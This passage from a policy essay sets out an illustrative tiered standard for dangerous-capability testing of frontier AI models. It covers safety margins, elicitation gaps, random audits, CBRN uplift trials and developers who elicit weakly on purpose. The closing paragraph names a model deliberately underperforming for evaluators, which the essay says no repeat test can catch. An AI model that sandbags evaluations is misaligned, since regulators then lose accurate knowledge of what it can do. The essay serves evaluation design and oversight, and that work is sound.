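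Evaluators also need to keep checking, because a pilot of six weeks or four months might miss the next important model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

Even a well-supported finding may not lead to action. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. The study counted a response only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly. Because outsiders can't tell whether they did, developers should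 list each significant outside finding in their next report and explain what they did about it.

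## A tiered standard for one safety evaluation, worked through

A regulator could combine the parts that already exist for AI into one tiered standard. The scheme described here is an illustration that no company or government has adopted, and its models, scores and margins are invented.

Suppose the regulator has a 200-item test of a dangerous capability, such as troubleshooting experiments with viruses. It sets the capability threshold at 60% because it wants extra safeguards on any model that could, at its best, get that share of such items right.

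### Three tiers and one rule

| Tier | What the developer does | Safety margin | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs a fixed procedure, with the same prompts, tools and budget for every model | 10 points | Outside evaluators audit a random sample |
| 2 | Elicits the model's best performance, documents how, and scores it on 200 fresh items of the same kind | 2 points | The regulator reviews the records, and evaluators repeat some of the work |
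| 3 | Adds a trial with people or realistic tasks | A separate limit, set in advance | An outside evaluator checks every trial |

The developer reports the Tier 1 score at every tier, so readers can always compare models under the same procedure. A tier is enough if:

score + 1.645 × standard error + margin < 60%

The standard error is √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of items). Multiplying it by 1.645 allows for chance variation in the score. If the margin exactly covers what the default benchmark misses, a model at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing.

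| Model and tier | Score | Allowance for luck | Margin | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Tier 1 | 42% | 5.7 | 10 | 57.7% | The default is enough |
| B, Tier 1 | 47% | 5.8 | 10 | 62.8% | The developer must measure |
| B, Tier 2, modest gap | 51% | 5.8 | 2 | 58.8% | The model passes |
| B, Tier 2, large gap | 58% | 5.7 | 2 | 65.7% | The model goes to Tier 3 |

If elicitation raises Model B's score only to 51%, measuring is worthwhile, because the gap is four points rather than the default ten. If elicitation raises it to 58%, the gap is 11 points, and even the default margin was slightly too small.

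Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, often requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. According to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, automated tests are also particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review.

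For the rule to work, the developer has to register its run in advance, and only that run can count. Otherwise a model right at the threshold would have about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five runs on different sets of items. The fresh items also have to be as hard as the old ones. Keller and colleagues found that the difficulty labels on a set of science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models, so the regulator should use earlier models' results to match the difficulty of the two sets.

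### How the margin and the number of items change the outcome

| Items | Margin | Model A (42%) | Model B (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 57.7%, passes | 62.8%, must measure |
| 100 | 10 | 60.1%, must measure | 65.2%, must measure |
| 1,000 | 10 | 54.6%, passes | 59.6%, passes |
| 200 | 5 | 52.7%, passes | 57.8%, passes |
| 200 | 15 | 62.7%, must measure | 67.8%, must measure |

Each change from the first row alters the outcome for one of the models, although neither model has changed. Model B would pass with 200 items if the margin were below about 7.2 points, and it would need about 750 items to pass with a margin of ten.

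The margin matters more than the number of items. Adding items can lower Model B's result by at most 5.8 points, and good items are expensive to write. Lowering the margin costs nothing, so developers would probably lobby hardest over it.

Using more items also spares developers of safe models unnecessary work. The highest passing score at Tier 1 is 44%. A model with a true success rate of 42% under the default would score above that about a quarter of the time, and its developer would have to run its own measurement because of bad luck. With 1,000 items, this would almost never happen.

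### Setting the margin from measured gaps

The regulator could start by having evaluators measure the elicitation gap for ten recent models on this test. Suppose the gaps are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10 points. The largest gap, 10 points, is a better margin than the average of 4.6, which would have been too small for half of the models. If the next model resembles these ten, there is about a one in 11 chance that its gap will be larger than 10 points.

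The margin might have to be much larger on another test. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread of 10.4 points. If that spread is a standard deviation and the gains follow a bell curve, a margin of 29 points would cover 95% of models. Only models scoring about 25% or less could then stay at Tier 1. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives a margin of less than one point. Both figures are rough because they are based on six models and leave out gains from better prompts and tools.

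A regulator also can't reliably guess the gap from signs that a model was constrained during testing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which describes an exercise in testing AI agents, reports that one model hit its token limit in about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much higher limit barely improved its success rate.

Evaluators should measure each gap by running the default and the elicited set-up on the same items. If Model B scores 47% with the default on one set of items and 51% with elicitation on another, the 95% interval for the four-point gap is about −6 to 14 points. On a shared set, Model B might solve 14 items only with elicitation and six only with the default. The gap would still be four points, but the interval would narrow to about 0 to 8 points.

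Existing rules leave the size of the margin open. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's Code requires companies to consider previous gaps or limitations in their evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company as saying it may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress is faster than its "safety buffer" allows for. The review criticises the company for giving too little detail about how it ensures the buffer is wide enough.

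### Auditing developers that stay at Tier 1

Developers that choose to measure are a biased sample, because they probably expect small gaps. A margin based only on their results would be too low for everyone else. Random audits would correct this and discourage developers from building models that do unusually badly under the default.

Each year, outside evaluators would pick some of the models that passed at Tier 1 and put them through Tier 2. If the evaluators raised Model A from 42% to 55%, its result would be 62.8%, and it would have to go to Tier 3.

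Suppose 40 models pass at Tier 1 in a year and four of them should have failed. Auditing eight models at random gives a 61% chance of catching at least one of the four, and auditing 16 gives an 88% chance. Eight clean audits would still be weak evidence that the default works, since there would be about an 8% chance of getting them even if ten of the 40 models should have failed. The regulator should therefore combine results over several years.

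A regulator could split its audits evenly between models that barely passed and a random sample of the rest. Models that barely passed are the most likely to fail an audit, but auditing only those would miss a model with a low score and a very large gap. The regulator should audit models with open weights before release.

A levy on every developer that uses Tier 1 could fund the audits, so that a developer wouldn't face a large bill just because the regulator happened to pick its model.

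### When to retire the default

The regulator should replace the default test or procedure in any of these cases:

- More than half of new models fail at Tier 1, so the default saves little work.
- Audits repeatedly find gaps larger than the margin.
- Models do much better on old items than on fresh ones of equal difficulty, which suggests contamination.
- A review finds too many faulty items.
- A year has passed and nobody has confirmed that the test still works.

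If the gaps are too large but the items are still good, raising the default's computing budget may be enough. New items need more care, because a score of 60% on a harder test represents more ability. If the same reference models score ten points lower on the new items, the regulator should lower the threshold by about ten points. It should also publish a new version number so that nobody accidentally compares results from different versions.

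### What a Tier 3 trial involves

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials of this kind. Amazon and Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some also had an unreleased AI model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Dozens of experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

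The researchers set their criteria in advance. The main criterion required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met it. Yet experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions as expert-level across the four fields. A developer that relied on this warning sign alone would have overestimated the confirmed uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again, and it no longer exceeded the criteria.

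This study's criterion was whether uplift was proven. A standard with the same criterion would reward small trials, because a trial with few participants rarely produces a statistically significant result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much cheaper trial comparing the AI company's Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3. It had few participants, no laboratory work and only one pathogen, and its result wasn't statistically significant. Such a trial can inform a decision but can't show that a model is safe.

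At Tier 3, the developer should instead have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below a limit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, show how hard this would be. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, these results wouldn't meet the standard, even though the AI group did slightly worse.

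With success this rare, ruling out a doubling would take at least about 250 people in each group, even if AI made no difference. Easier tasks would need fewer people but would provide less evidence about the whole process. The developer should keep strict safeguards in place while it waits for the result.

### A score may not track real harm

The most serious objection is that nobody knows whether a model that scores 60% on the test is dangerous. Hong and colleagues chose AI models that did well on biology benchmarks, yet access to them didn't significantly increase success in the laboratory. On computer-based biology tasks, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). A threshold based on written tasks could therefore be far too strict for laboratory work.

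It could also become too lenient. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the step in Hong and colleagues' trial where participants had to choose and join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces and method in their final attempt, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the disappointing result. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a Tier 3 result should expire when much better models arrive.

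The best fix is to use the test only to rule out danger. *Declare and Justify* explains that this works only if success on the test is necessary for the dangerous task. If attackers can get around the tested skill, for example by hiring someone who has it, a low score is weak evidence of safety. The regulator should ask experts to look for such workarounds and use Tier 3 results to revise the threshold.

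It may also need different thresholds for different attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately by user type and expertise. A lone novice may gain information but lack the skill to use it, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm:

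expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the chance of success to 8%, expected harm rises to $120 million, so the model adds $70 million. The next step is to adjust for access. Restricting a model to trusted users lowers the added harm, while publishing its weights can raise it, so two models with the same score may need different thresholds.

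The method is useful because a regulator must state its assumptions to use it. But Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for hacking as illustrative and conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical minimum. This problem has no adequate fix yet for a biological test, so the regulator should present the 60% threshold as a judgement.

### Gaps may grow from one model to the next

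A margin based on past models works only if the next model is similar to them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually achieve more with large computing budgets, so a fixed budget can understate their performance by a growing amount. If the largest gap was 4 points in one generation, 7 in the next and 10 in the third, a 10-point margin may be too small for the fourth.

The trend isn't the same for every technique. In the same study, splitting a budget among ten independent attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks and sometimes lowered their scores. The regulator therefore has to measure the whole gap again instead of assuming that every part of it will grow.

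A good fix is to make the margin expire with each generation. Every developer would have to put its first model of a new generation through Tier 2, whatever its default score, and the regulator would use the results to set a margin for later models. This doesn't cover gaps that open after release. If the developer still controls the model, the regulator can require a new test and tighter safeguards, but for open weights the only adequate fix is a larger margin at the start.

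### Small developers may not be able to afford it

Tier 1 is cheap, but Tier 3 could cost more than a small company can pay. Hong and colleagues' trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so its 153 participants could have spent up to about 24,000 hours in total. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour for that time would cost nearly half a million dollars, before the laboratory and staff.

Exempting small developers would be dangerous, and it would be unfair to competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that if only some companies accept the cost of audits, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage. It would be better to make testing cheaper:

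- The regulator can use an easier test for models that are far from the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes that the full test may be needlessly expensive for them, and that an easier one will raise the alarm first.
- A public institute can do the elicitation for small developers. The EU's Code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.
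- Several developers can share a trial. With 75 people per group, testing four models separately takes 600 people, but testing them together against one comparison group takes 375.
- A developer can skip Tier 3 and adopt the safeguards as if its model had failed.

These measures would probably be enough for a small company that keeps control of its model. They don't help a company that wants to publish its weights, because users can remove the safeguards. That company would have to wait for a shared trial or keep the weights private, and neither option is adequate if its business depends on a quick open release.

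A developer must not save resources by doing Tier 2 badly. The International Network leaves open whether a lower-compute version of an evaluation counts as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. Until there is better evidence, a small developer that lacks the resources for full elicitation should keep the ten-point margin.

### A developer may elicit weakly on purpose

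In the example, Model B passes at 51% and fails at 58%. A developer can therefore avoid an expensive trial by stopping at 51%, even if it could reach 58%. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams may face pressure to narrow their work or approve a model too soon.

Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes hacking tests by Meta on which other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The writer picked these examples, and they don't show that anyone deliberately chose a weak method. But outsiders would have trouble telling if a company had, because Reed and colleagues found little about elicitation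 in company reports.

The standard should set a minimum amount of elicitation. The developer would have to fix refusals and software faults, raise the budget until the score levels off, and hand over its records, including the settings it tried and rejected. A simple rule, like the output floor for banks, would also stop the Tier 2 score from falling below the Tier 1 score.

Outside evaluators should then repeat the elicitation for a random sample of models, and the higher score should count. They need to tune on other items but run the final test on the same items the developer used. If they reached 58% on a different set of 200 items, the 95% interval for their seven-point lead over the developer's 51% would be about −3 to 17 points, so the developer could attribute the lead to chance. If they used the same items, solving 22 that the developer's run had missed and missing eight that it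 had solved, the interval would be about 2 to 12 points.

Even a clear lead wouldn't prove that the developer cheated, because the evaluators may have had a better idea. The penalty shouldn't depend on intent. If outsiders clearly beat a developer's score, the developer could lose the two-point margin and have to use the ten-point one for its next model. A score of 51% would then give a result of 66.8%, so stopping early would no longer avoid the trial.

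These repairs would catch most careless work and make cheating risky. They would fail if the outside evaluators missed the same ability, for instance because the model deliberately underperformed for them too. That case has no adequate repair, because repeating the test would produce the same low score.
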